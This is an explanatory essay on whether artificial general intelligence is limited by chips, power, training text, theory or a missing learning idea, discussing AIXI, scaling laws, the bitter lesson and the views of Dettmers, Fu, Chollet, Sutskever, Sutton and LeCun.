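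Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In NVIDIA's data-centre chips since the mid-2000s, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.44 years, while the size and bandwidth of memory have taken at least 3.3 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic gets more than 120 times faster in a decade, while memory size and bandwidth grow at most about eightfold. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. By the end of 2025, SK Hynix and Micron had already sold all the HBM they expected to make in 2026.

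This shortage mostly affects mass use. A model with 20 trillion parameters, stored as 4-bit numbers, takes up 10 terabytes, half the memory of a Rubin rack, so one rack is enough to run a prototype of that size. A company that serves the public needs many racks. Lockwood points out that a massive model occupies a lot of HBM to answer even a single prompt, which makes each token much more expensive.

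A prototype that runs on one rack of chips, or even on ten, needs no new power station. A data centre drawing 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, would hold roughly 5,000 racks of the Rubin generation. Each rack with its share of the cooling would therefore draw about 400 kilowatts, as much as a few hundred homes. The large laboratories need far more power. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI may have more than 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026. It also projects that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, will have 10 gigawatts a year later, and that OpenAI may have as much. Much of this power will serve customers, and what is left for research limits how many experiments a laboratory can run.

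OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025 with a planned investment of $500 billion, and later described it as 10 gigawatts of data centres, or $50 billion per gigawatt. A company that spends this much needs paying customers, so most of the money is for serving large numbers of users. A prototype that matched the simple lifetime calculation would cost a tiny fraction of that investment.

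Some forecasters expected money and chips to run short sooner. *AI and Compute*, a report from 2022, predicted that the growth of training runs would become unsustainable in December 2025. Even if its estimate of the available chips was ten times too low, the date would move only to December 2026. The report assumed that growth would continue at its earlier, very fast pace. The compute used to train notable models has since grown about fourfold a year, slowly enough for the supply of chips to keep up.

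Text is the one supply on this list that factories cannot increase. A 2-gigawatt system, which a large laboratory might have in 2027, could perform about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in four months. By the rule given earlier, this is enough to train a network that uses 10 trillion parameters for each token on 1.2 quadrillion tokens. One 2024 estimate of the world's public, human-written text is around 300 trillion tokens, a quarter of that amount. The stock therefore limits how much further a laboratory can enlarge a conventional LLM, although developers can reuse text, select it more carefully or have existing models write more. This limit would hardly matter to a prototype that learned like a person, since people become competent adults after perhaps a few hundred million words.

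### Whether chips are near their limits

All of this describes the chips of 2026, and specialists disagree about how much better chips can become. Tim Dettmers, who develops methods for running large models on modest hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that little improvement is left. In the essay's central passage, which Appel reproduces in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he accuses most writers on AGI of treating hardware as an abstract idea when "computation is physical". Dettmers has since disclosed that an AI model produced more than 95% of the essay's wording from his dictation, although the argument is his own.

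FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a podcast on which Dettmers debated the question, summarises his case as diminishing returns and the time and energy needed to move data from memory. Smaller arithmetic units do little to reduce either the time or the energy. The slow growth of memory described above fits this argument, as does an older model in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which predicts that transistor-based graphics processors will reach a limit between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers. Byrnes's gaming card, the RTX 4090, already reaches 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the predicted limit is between 1.2 and 12 times its current speed.

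Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels at the cloud company Together AI, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* that better kernels would get much more out of existing hardware. Kernels are the low-level programs that tell a chip how to carry out each operation. His main figures, given in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), are that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu adds that the models of the time had trained on older chips, so they did not yet reflect the newest clusters of more than 100,000 processors.

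Fu also expects gains from 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that 4-bit arithmetic made training one large model 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic did, and tripled peak speed in use. Converting the finished model DeepSeek-R1 to 4-bit numbers changed its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests by only about 1%. NVIDIA sells the chips and Together AI sells time on them, so both companies benefit when customers believe that the hardware can still deliver much more performance.

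Dettmers and Fu can both be right, since a chip can be close to its physical limit and still sit idle most of the time. By Fu's own figures, his remedy could speed up training at most fivefold, by raising chip use from 20% to 100%, which no real program achieves. Combined with the 1.9-fold gain from using numbers with fewer bits, the speedup would be at most about tenfold. A laboratory could not repeat that last gain many times, because few bits are left to remove.

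A tenfold improvement in chips matters a great deal to a company paying for gigawatts of power, but much less to whether a prototype is possible. Existing clusters can already train a prototype that needs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP, and a tenfold gain would make no practical difference to one that needs 10⁴¹. Dettmers's conclusion about AGI therefore depends on his claim about hardware and on two further assumptions, that AGI needs much more computing than current chips can supply and that no better algorithm will reduce the amount.

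### Whether new ideas need large computers

If the missing piece is a better algorithm, the remaining hardware question is whether researchers need large computers to find it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where past improvements came from. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer in 2023 could reach a given level of performance with one 22,000th of the training compute needed in 2012.

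The team took a small modern network and removed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much extra compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, so all of them together, including the change of basic architecture, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates for better data and other changes that the team did not test raised the total to about 76, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

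They then tested whether some improvements grow with scale. They compared the transformer, the design from 2017 behind today's LLMs, with its predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one token at a time. Each design was trained at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer, and the team fitted a scaling law to the results:

error = 1.9 + *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

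Here *C* is training compute, and the fitted numbers *a* and *α* depend on the design. The 1.9 is error that no amount of training removes. The transformer had the larger *α*, so its error fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that size, moving from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Better balancing network size against the amount of training text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the original estimate. Because the gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the logarithmic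 total.

These results cast doubt on the yearly rate of efficiency improvement that rescued Cotra's model. A series of ever larger transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an old LSTM, but shows no yearly improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% rate may be counting growth in compute twice, once as compute and again as better algorithms.

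The factor of 352 is extrapolated a long way from very small networks, and Gundlach and colleagues say it is sensitive to the fitted exponent for LSTMs. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so the real gap may be smaller. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. It also includes no experiments on training data. Patel and Han challenged it on this point in September 2026, arguing in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that better text explains most of the recent gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite the piece in their revised paper and accept that new datasets could have a larger effect than they assumed, although most of the older web datasets they looked at were within a factor of three of one another.

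Researchers looking for a missing idea might overlook it because it looks mediocre on a small computer. A laboratory might test a new design at small scale, see a gain of 20% and drop it, even though it would have been a hundred times better on a large cluster. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may even do worse at small scale and better at large scale.

The transformer itself was easier to spot. Its inventors trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. Gundlach and colleagues themselves estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. Small experiments were therefore enough to find it, although researchers needed large ones to learn how much it would improve with scale. Byrnes expects that a future algorithm with a much better scaling law could come from a start-up or a university,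 because people run many more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones.

Dettmers's own work is a recent example of research on a small budget. Dettmers (2026) describes how he and four colleagues set out to build an agent that repairs software, using 32 graphics processors. They could not check thousands of real bugs, so they pointed an existing model at a random function in working code, told it there was a bug nearby, and used the improvements it made as training examples. A user can now adapt a 32-billion-parameter model to a private codebase with a couple of days of processor time, and Dettmers says the adapted model matches or beats the one that produced its training examples on that codebase. The team needed little money to find the method, but it relied on GLM-4.5-Air, an LLM that another company had already trained on a much larger cluster.

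## Existing theories of intelligence and whether a prototype needs one

If chips are not what holds back a prototype, theory is the next building block to examine. People use the word "theory" for three different things:

- A definition states what counts as intelligence, so that builders can tell whether a machine has it.
- A recipe is a procedure that produces an intelligent machine when somebody follows it.
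- An explanation tells builders why a recipe works and when it will fail.

Bakers had good recipes for leavened bread thousands of years before anyone could explain that yeast is a living organism. Similarly, training large neural networks works in practice, although nobody can fully explain why. AI researchers also have a precise definition of intelligence and a method that works in theory, but no computer can run that method.

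### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI and tried to write an equation for what those definitions had in common. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward.

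One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

The agent's overall score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon.)
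- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

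Suppose that only two environments existed, a guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe and a board game that takes 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A program that plays the board game perfectly but earns nothing in the guessing game scores 1/1,024. A crude learner that earns half the reward in the guessing game and none in the board game scores 1/16, which is 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that records which actions paid off after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

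The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter note that intelligence tests reward this preference. Almost everybody continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because different weights would rank agents differently.

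Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know how well a human would score on the measure, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. A machine could therefore have a high Υ and still not be an AGI.

No one can calculate Υ, either. To find the shortest program that describes something, a researcher would have to run all the shorter programs and check their output. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. A computer can keep getting closer to the true value but can never establish how close it is. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition does not also have to be a test. For example, mathematicians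 have a sound definition of a random sequence, although no finite set of tests can prove that a given sequence is random.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The recipe that goes with this definition begins with prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out an ideal way to predict the next symbol of any sequence:

1. List every possible computer program.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length in bits).
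3. Discard the programs whose output does not begin with the symbols seen so far.
4. For each possible next symbol, add up the weights of the remaining programs that produce it. The symbol's share of the total weight is its probability.

For example, suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs match it. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever, so its next symbol is 0. The other is 15 bits long and prints only ones from this point on, so its next symbol is 1. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or 97%.

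Solomonoff induction learns quickly, measured by the number of symbols it has to see. Let *p* be the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. If a program of *K* bits generates the sequence, the squared errors (1 − *p*)² add up to at most ½ × ln 2 × *K*, even over an infinite sequence. For a 100-bit program, the limit is about 35. Each time the method gives the correct symbol a probability below one half, it adds more than a quarter to this sum, so this can happen at most 138 times.

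An agent must also choose what to do. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, joined Solomonoff's predictor to decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The resulting agent, AIXI, treats the world as an unknown program *q* and repeats these steps:

1. Keep every program *q* that would have produced all the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's own past actions.
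2. Give each of them a weight of 2^(−length of *q*).
3. For every possible plan, work out the future reward that the plan would earn under each *q*, and add up these rewards using the weights.
4. Carry out the first action of the plan with the highest total.

AIXI starts with no knowledge of chess, language or physics. It learns about them from experience, because step 1 keeps only the programs that describe them correctly. Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI also has the highest possible Υ, because Legg and Hutter derived that measure from the theory of AIXI.

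Hutter proves only a weaker claim, that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. He describes two worlds in which the agent's first action determines whether it is rewarded forever or never, and the right action in one world is wrong in the other. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot choose reliably, however intelligent it is, so AIXI cannot do well in every environment.

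### What a computable version would cost

AIXI has to consider infinitely many programs, including those that never stop, so no computer can run it. Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and allows each one at most *t* computing steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl first searches through all mathematical proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs whose estimates are provably never too high. In every cycle it runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

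There are about 2^*l* programs of length *l*, so each action costs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. Take *l* = 100 bits, enough to store about a dozen characters of text. That allows roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips performs about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at its 8-bit peak. Even if every program needed only a single operation, the cluster would take:

1.3 × 10³⁰ ÷ (2 × 10²⁰ per second) ≈ 6 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 200 years

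This is the time for one action. Colossus 2 would still need about 14 years. If each program got 10¹⁵ operations, which is Carlsmith's best guess for what the brain does in one second, the smaller cluster would need 2 × 10¹⁷ years, millions of times the age of the universe. Each additional bit of program length doubles the time, and few useful programs fit into 100 bits. The initial search for proofs takes much more computation still, because a proof about a program is longer than the program.

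The component argument holds that theory and hardware both exist. This is true if the theory is AIXI, but the hardware cannot run it, so the laboratory still cannot build a prototype. Hutter says he has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions" and expects it to be very difficult to remove the factor 2^*l* without losing generality. He also thinks practical systems will need special-purpose methods from the start to cut down the search.

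### An essay that finds no gaps

One essay on an online forum claims that there are "no gaps in our knowledge" of how to build AGI. According to the essay, the technology is already available, and only the high cost of educating the machine makes AGI a poor investment.

The essay's main worked example is a program that learns sums. The program can read a screen and display symbols on it, and its teacher can press a button for "happy" or "not happy". The teacher shows it 1 + 1 with the answer 2, 1 + 2 with 3, and 3 + 7 with 10. The program then generates candidate answers and stores which ones the teacher has rejected. It displays an answer when it estimates a better than even chance of success, or after a minute. When the teacher presents 7 + 3 and approves the answer 10, the program learns that the order of the numbers does not matter. For 7 + 4 it answers 21, which the teacher rejects before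 approving 11.

A program like this could learn a simple regularity from rewards, as reinforcement learning programs had done for decades. But it could do equally well in the example without adding, by using a table of the sums it has seen and a rule for swapping the two numbers. The only unseen sum it gets right is one it had seen with the numbers reversed. A better test would be 8 + 5 with no hint.

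The author also does not explain where the candidate rules come from. For sums, a designer can supply a short list. For an unfamiliar task, the program would have to search a space of possible rules that doubles with every bit of rule length, and this growth makes AIXItl impossible to run. The author says the one-minute timer deals with problems that never finish. The limit *t* does the same in AIXItl, but stopping a search does not produce the answer.

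### What scaling laws predict

Researchers who train neural networks have a theory of a more modest sort, which they obtained by measurement. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) traces its history. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues found that error falls predictably as networks and datasets grow, in translation, speech recognition and other tasks. Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, then found predictable relationships between training compute and the error of language models. Hoffmann's team, at DeepMind, fitted this formula:

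error = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The error is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a text. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The 1.69 remains because nobody can predict every next word.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of 1.99. For a network a quarter of that size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about the same computing power, the formula gives 1.94. DeepMind built this network, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher, as the formula predicts.

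The formula can also be used to calculate how much more training compute a developer needs to lower error. Halving both of the terms that can shrink takes 7.7 times as many parameters and 12 times as many tokens, or about 90 times the compute. Researchers at Epoch AI later corrected the fit, and their constants give a figure closer to 50 times, which is still a large increase.

A developer cannot use the formula to predict which abilities the money will buy. An error of 1.99 means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 13.6%, and 1.94 means 14.4%. Nobody can tell from those numbers whether the better model can check a proof. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that the training data determine which abilities a model gains as its error falls, while the scaling law determines only how much it costs to reach a given error. Networks that reach the same error on the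 same data tend to have similar abilities, even if their designs differ.

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and researchers disagree about why. Part of the effect comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 35%. On a graph this looks like a sudden leap, although the underlying skill grew smoothly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) accepts that the choice of score can make performance on tasks easier or harder to predict, but reports that prediction remains a challenge even with carefully chosen scores.

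*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pre-training error. A linear trend, after a suitable transformation of the scores, fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Predictions work better under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which task accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute, but notes that training after the pre-training stage can shift the results substantially. A laboratory can therefore forecast progress on a familiar benchmark with some confidence, but it has no comparable way to forecast the arrival of general intelligence because it has no earlier measurements of general intelligence to extrapolate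 from.

### What researchers can explain about neural networks

A scaling law describes a pattern without explaining it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about finding explanations, but they write that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Nobody knows why error follows a power law, and no framework can reliably predict the exponents, such as the 0.34 and 0.28 above, before they are measured. It is also unclear why some training algorithms consistently work better than others on LLMs.

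Researchers can record every parameter of a network at every moment of its training, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Networks are still hard to explain because billions of parameters influence one another, and because researchers have not found a simple way to describe the structure of the training data.

Theorists have had some success in explaining how neural networks train. The learning rate sets how far the training program moves the parameters at each step. If the error were a simple bowl-shaped function of the parameters, each step would overshoot the minimum by more than the last once the curvature exceeded 2 divided by the learning rate (200 for a learning rate of 0.01). In experiments that used the whole dataset at every step, the curvature rose to about this limit and then stayed there. Theorists have since worked out why it stops rising, and their predictions closely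 match the measurements. Other theoretical results let developers tune settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one.

These results help engineers train networks more cheaply, but no one can tell from them whether a network with a given error will be able to run a business or do original research. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect the field to solve within a decade, and general intelligence is not among them.

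### The bitter lesson

Some researchers think the missing theory does not matter much. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for this view in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into the program. This helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a general method running on much more hardware overtakes their program.

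*Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on the essay, lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as the cases where this happened. Sutton ends by advising researchers to build in only the methods for finding knowledge, not the knowledge people have already found.

Part of the argument is that training can find programs that nobody could write. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by the brightness of each pixel. People recognise the animals at once but cannot state the rule they use. A neural network can learn one from labelled photographs. If intelligence consists largely of rules like this, builders need only a method of learning, a way to score the result, and enough computing power, not a theory of what the finished mind contains.

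But the learning method is itself a very valuable piece of theory. If the developers of Grok 4 had spent its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute on blind search, at one operation per program, they could have tried every 88-bit program, which is only as long as 11 characters of text. They could train a very large network instead because each training step moves the parameters towards a lower error. Computing power has replaced theories of grammar, chess and vision, but not the knowledge of how to learn efficiently. Sutton later came to doubt that LLMs are the right general method.

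In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a repost of the essay, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks which problems are similar enough to the ones where search and learning have succeeded. All four of Sutton's cases have a clear score that is easy to obtain. A chess game has a winner, and a transcript either matches the recording or does not. A ten-year research programme gets its score late and people dispute it, so a computer cannot try a billion variations and keep the best. The bitter lesson is strong evidence that builders can make a prototype without a theory of each ability, as long as they can measure that ability.

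### Steam engines and nuclear weapons

Some technologies came before the theory that explains them, and others came after it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, although it wasted about 99% of the heat from its fuel. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient such engines can be in 1824, after James Watt and others had already made them several times as efficient. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines and aircraft as precedents for neural networks, because engineers built the machine first and its success then prompted the science. But Newcomen had some science to draw on, since his engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which scientists had demonstrated in the previous century.

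The theory of nuclear weapons came before the weapons themselves. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that bombarding uranium with neutrons produces much lighter elements, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus was splitting. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a small quantity of one kind of uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. Their estimate of the quantity was far too low, but it persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously. By August 1945 the physicists trusted their understanding of the uranium bomb enough that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without testing the complete weapon. They tested the plutonium bomb before using it because its mechanism was harder to calculate.

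The two cases differ in how much engineers can learn from a failed attempt. A bad steam engine still pumps some water, so an engineer can change one part, measure the result and keep the improvement. A piece of uranium below the critical mass does not explode at all. Nobody could have reached the bomb by improving small nuclear explosions, and no government would have paid for the enormous uranium separation plants without a calculation to justify them.

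LLMs, like early steam engines, have improved step by step without a full theory of why they work. Even a small, poor model predicts text a little, and each improvement lowers its prediction error. If such improvements are enough to produce a prototype, its builders won't need a theory, only the patience and money to keep measuring and improving. But if some necessary ability appears only once the right mechanism is in place, a falling error won't show how close they are to it, and they will need a theory to know what to look for.

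## The argument that a basic idea is missing

Several prominent AI researchers believe that LLMs lack such a mechanism and that more chips will not supply it. Their case compares how LLMs and people learn:

1. If LLMs lacked only resources, an LLM with more computation and data than a person ever gets would learn at least as well as a person.
2. The largest LLMs have passed that point. Their training compute exceeds the likeliest estimates for a human lifetime, and they train on tens of thousands of times as much text as a person hears and reads while growing up.
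3. They still need far more examples than people do to learn a new skill, and they cope less well with situations unlike those they trained on.
4. Therefore they lack something other than resources.

This is a good argument about learning, but it leaves open how large the missing idea is and whether a first prototype needs it. A system that learned inefficiently from nearly everything people have written might still pass the test of broad competence. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution built into the newborn brain. The people who make the argument disagree about what is missing.

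### Learning a new skill from few examples

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, which *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises as the ability to acquire new skills from minimal experience. Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after 10 games and the other after 10 million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. Developers can make a program skilled at a known task by giving it enough training data, so that skill alone is weak evidence of how the program will handle the next task.

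In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rules use basic notions such as symmetry and rotation. Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize with Chollet to reward solutions, said in *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." He expected an outsider to win. Sequoia added that a solution would seem to require different tokens from those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, two leading LLMs of the time, and a different way of learning them.

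That forecast has failed. The ARC Prize has verified a score of 98% on these puzzles for Google's LLM Gemini 3.1 Pro, above the 85% that Knoop and Chollet had asked for. But LLMs made little progress on the puzzles until developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering. Chollet's supporters can fairly call that a new idea, although it came from work on LLMs. On ARC-AGI-3, a later test made up of small games without instructions, the best score under the ARC Prize's standard conditions rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. A high score doesn't prove that a system learns efficiently, because a developer can train it on thousands of similar games first.

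Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry weight because he helped start the race to build larger models. He was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* credits him with the idea that more parameters, data and computing power could bring huge jumps in ability. By November 2025 he had changed his emphasis. Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases unlike their training examples.

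Sutskever compared two students in that interview. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks LLMs resemble the first. This would explain why a model that can win programming contests can also introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

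Sutskever adds, in a passage reposted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, that a human being is not an AGI if the term means a system that already knows how to do everything. People lack most of that knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. His ideal is closer to a very bright 15-year-old who can learn any job. This is the standard Voss uses for general intelligence, rather than broad competence.

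A commenter on Astral Codex Ten explains why slow learning would matter at work. A new employee may need to see a task five or ten times, but an AI agent that learns 100 times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, which few managers would provide. For a common task, a laboratory can get around this by collecting the demonstrations once and giving every customer a copy of the trained model, but that does not work for a single firm's unusual filing rules.

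*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports Sutskever's prediction that a 100-fold increase in scale would improve models but not transform them. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, an increase of that size will take a little over three years, so nobody can fully test the prediction until about 2029. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 came within six months, which suggests that he may have underestimated how much laboratories could still improve LLMs with modest growth in scale and better training.

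Sutskever's own search for a new approach also uses a lot of hardware. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts the total funding of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at $8 billion, including $5 billion from NVIDIA. According to Xataka, NVIDIA has also promised the company access to Rubin-generation hardware. It works in almost complete secrecy. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a first product might be near, but such rumours are not evidence that Sutskever has found a new approach.

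### Learning from the results of actions

Sutton thinks LLMs generalise poorly because they learn from the wrong source. During pre-training, an LLM learns what a person would probably write next. It does not learn what would happen if it acted, or find out when an action goes wrong. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a system like this has no real goal, and so no standard for judging one action better than another. Animals learn by trying things and noticing the results. He suggested that researchers who understood how a squirrel learns would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

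For example, an LLM that has read thousands of recipes can write a plausible one for baking bread at high altitude. If the loaf collapses, a baker can use less yeast and try again. The LLM benefits from what the baker learns only if somebody writes it down. Supporters of the bitter lesson often cite LLMs as its greatest success because these models turn computing power into ability. Sutton has mixed feelings about this because he sees the text that LLMs imitate as one more store of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs.

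Laboratories already do some of what Sutton recommends when they use reinforcement learning. In 2025, he and David Silver, another pioneer of the method, cited DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million by trial and error, with a program checking each one.

Mathematics has since produced the clearest evidence that LLMs are not limited to what people already know. Zvi, in *AI #196*, a newsletter issue from Thanksgiving 2026, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The first proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to reduce it to 76,000 lines. The result refutes the claim that a system which began by imitating text can never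 contribute to new knowledge, though it does not show what an LLM can discover alone, because a human mathematician shares the credit. It also fits Sutton's view, since a model can practise mathematics against an automatic check.

### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI systems need a world model, a component that predicts how the world will change if the system takes a given action. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he regards LLMs as a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI.

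According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun gave two pieces of evidence in October 2026: no robot can match what a ten-year-old does without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. He concludes that language turned out to be easy, unlike the real world. These gaps are real, but AGI as defined here concerns cognitive tasks, so a system that could not load a dishwasher might still qualify. The teenager has also spent about 16 years watching how objects move before the first driving lesson.

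LeCun makes a similar point with numbers. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his estimates:

- An LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes of visual information a second, or roughly 100 terabytes in all.

If this comparison is fair, it weakens the general argument for a missing idea, because a small child then learns from more data than an LLM. Part of what LLMs lack would be data, which is a resource rather than an idea. But most of the child's 100 terabytes is repetitive, because each moment looks almost the same as the last. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason, so a mind does not need it.

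LeCun's proposed solution is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A program that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes computation on details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree beside a road. JEPA instead converts each scene into a short list of numbers that describes its important features, then predicts the next list from the current one. A robot can use these predictions to compare possible actions before it moves. In 2025 researchers at Meta trained a JEPA model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms could then use it to pick up and place objects in laboratories that had not appeared in the training data. This result is useful but far from what a ten-year-old can do, so nobody has yet shown that world models are the missing piece either.

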